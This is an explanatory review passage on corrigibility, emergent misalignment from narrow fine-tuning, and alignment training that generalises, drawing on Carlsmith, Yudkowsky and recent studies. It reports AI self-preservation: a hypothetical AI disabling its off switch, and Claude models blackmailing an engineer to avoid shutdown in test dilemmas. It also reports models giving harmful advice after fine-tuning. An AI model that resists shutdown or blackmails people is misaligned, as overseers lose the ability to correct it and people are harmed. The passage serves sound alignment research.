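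Training on human writing may make an AI more likely to act on the concepts it has. Carlsmith (*Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, 2025) compares AI training with natural selection, which could not make people want to spread their genes as such because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, so these concepts can shape their motives.

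### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it, for instance by shutting it down or changing its goals, while it remains useful in other ways. Yudkowsky contrasts a corrigible AI with a "sovereign", whose goals match people's so exactly that they could safely let it act without control. Corrigibility matters because it might make an AI with imperfect goals safe. An AI could be harmless without being corrigible, just as most people would resist death or brainwashing but don't want to wipe out humanity.

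Corrigibility may have a simple core, because one aim might explain all the separate behaviours. A commenter on *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* recommends CAST (corrigibility as singular target), a proposal in which the AI's central goal is to empower the person it works for. An AI with this goal would follow that person's instructions and leave them in control. If it got the goal roughly right, it might also want people to fix the remaining errors. The commenter credits this idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who called it a "basin of corrigibility". An AI with slightly wrong values would not have this reason to welcome correction.

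If corrigible behaviours stem from a single aim, corrigibility resembles a natural latent. An observer could infer the aim from several different behaviours, and knowing the aim would explain why they occur together. But one behaviour alone would reveal little, because an AI might accept shutdown out of indifference. The world also contains few examples of a capable agent that fully accepts correction, so learners would see far fewer examples of corrigibility than of trees. The argument that corrigibility is a basin of attraction doesn't show that learners would find the concept, because it concerns an AI that already has roughly the right aim.

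Yudkowsky argues that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. Suppose an AI wants only to earn money for its owner, and expects to earn $10 million if it keeps running and nothing if someone switches it off. It has a reason to disable the switch. Its designers could make it value being switched off as much as earning $12 million, but then it would have a reason to press the switch itself. At exactly $10 million it would be indifferent, and would have no reason to keep the switch working.

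His case also draws on coherence arguments, which hold that an agent without one consistent goal can lose money through a series of trades that otherwise leaves it where it started. Carlsmith doubts that these arguments show much. An agent can have consistent preferences at each moment even if its aim changes from one moment to the next, and inconsistency may do little harm. He suggests judging each action by whether it follows the instructions, even if following them now leads to a shutdown that prevents the AI from following any later. But he accepts a simpler version of the worry, that an AI working hard towards a distant result will do better without constraints, so its planning will tend to push against them.

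This argument is mainly about motives. An AI could understand perfectly what it means to let people switch it off and still have strong reasons to stop them.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small data set, give some evidence on whether language models have a general concept of good and bad conduct. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as advising someone fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure rose to about 50% with the more capable GPT-4.1.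 Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. It also appeared in a model that had not been trained as an assistant, so the link between bad code and bad advice doesn't come from that training.

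One explanation is that models learn something like a single concept of bad character, and that adopting it is an easy way to fit the new data. Several studies support this:

- *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that could push GPT-4o towards misalignment. In the original training text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.
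- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened individual features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Adjusting features also returned misaligned models almost to normal. The features traced back to web stories about villains and domination.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found none that fitted the narrow data equally well while keeping the model better behaved in general.

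The last result bears most directly on naturalness, because it suggests that learners find the broad change more easily than the narrow one.

Other results count against a single concept. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that misbehaviour was strongest on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data. The average correlation between distance from that data and misbehaviour was −0.73. When they told the original models to be evil, the average was close to zero, though it varied widely between models. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect.

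They also compared the directions inside a model that separate its misaligned answers from its good ones. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. If misalignment were a single shared concept, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

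Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, in 104 combinations of model and data set. Many combinations had identical scores on the eight questions that researchers usually ask, but 68% of the pairs with identical scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. The score on those questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in the detailed results, however, so there seems to be a common component.

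The two newest models barely changed on average, although deception still rose considerably in one of them. The other may have been less affected because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its architecture. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of differences in response length.

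The evidence therefore favours several overlapping concepts of bad conduct over a single switch between good and evil. Because the models learned these concepts from human writing, including fiction, the experiments provide little evidence about minds that did not learn from human writing.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour without destroying its concepts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 41% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. The experimenters then strengthened the direction that had represented honesty before the fine-tuning. The honesty score rose to between 75% and 79%, and the misalignment rate fell to between 21% and 24%. The fine-tuned model still had a usable concept of honesty but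 was acting on it less.

### Alignment training that carries over

The effects of good training might spread, as those of bad training can. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on three such tests after different kinds of further training.

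| Further training | Amount of text | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that also give ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | 1% |

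In the advice data, unlike in the tests, a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. Training on the advice still matched the best result with far less text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. Training on dilemmas close to the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. The quality of the advice also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the misalignment rate was 19%.

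They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, none of which targeted the tests. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and further training on other tasks did not undo the gains from the constitution documents.

These results suggest that the model's concept of good conduct connects advice to others, descriptions of a character and its own actions. A natural abstraction would be expected to do this, but the model might also have learned to play a particular character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a test gave the AI a name other than Claude. After the constitution training, models also gave different answers about "Claude's" beliefs and their own. The experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from cheating if its training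 rewarded cheating. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Whether safe AI needs human concepts

Carlsmith argues that an AI can be safe even if its concepts differ somewhat from people's. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which he reads as arguing that training will give AIs strange drives, that the world they most want would be almost worthless to people, and that a superintelligence could bring that world about. Carlsmith finds the claim about strange drives plausible, but says the rest matters mainly for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals without limit. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and they need to do so only on the inputs they actually receive.

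He compares this to recognising cats. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough on new photographs. Similarly, an AI might act on "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI would still be safe if the two concepts agreed in the cases that matter, or if the differences led to strange behaviour but not to an attempt to seize power. Judging whether an action is honest is also easier than finding the most honest action, just as recognising a cat is easier than designing the most catlike image.

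This lowers the standard that natural abstractions have to meet, but a planner can still find the gaps in a rule, as in the forest example. The danger grows with the number of harmful plans available. If a rule has a 2.5% chance of missing each plan, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is about 5% with two plans and 92% with 100. Alignment researchers call this problem the nearest unblocked neighbour. Carlsmith acknowledges it, and it is one reason he wants people to restrict what AIs can do as well as what AIs want, especially while AIs are only moderately more capable than people. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in a superintelligence.

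His critics doubt that rules would hold even then. *Foom and Doom 2: Technical Alignment Is Hard* compares a pure rule to disgust at picking up insects. Someone with this disgust may happily pay another person to pick them up, and might choose to get rid of the disgust if it interfered with other goals. On this view, people's refusal to murder is much firmer because they also care about the suffering and death it would cause.

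The commenter who recommended CAST thinks that people follow norms largely because they care about their self-image, whereas AI training will mostly reward results. The AI's planning would then work against the rules, so it would be safer if the goal of the planning itself were to keep people in control.

Carlsmith also notes that nobody has given a detailed argument that corrigibility is fragile, in the sense that a slight difference in an AI's criteria, invisible in training, would probably lead to catastrophe. He takes some comfort from how well current models behave in new situations. Another commenter replied that this is weak evidence, because an AI that wanted only reward would also behave well as long as it could not escape human control.
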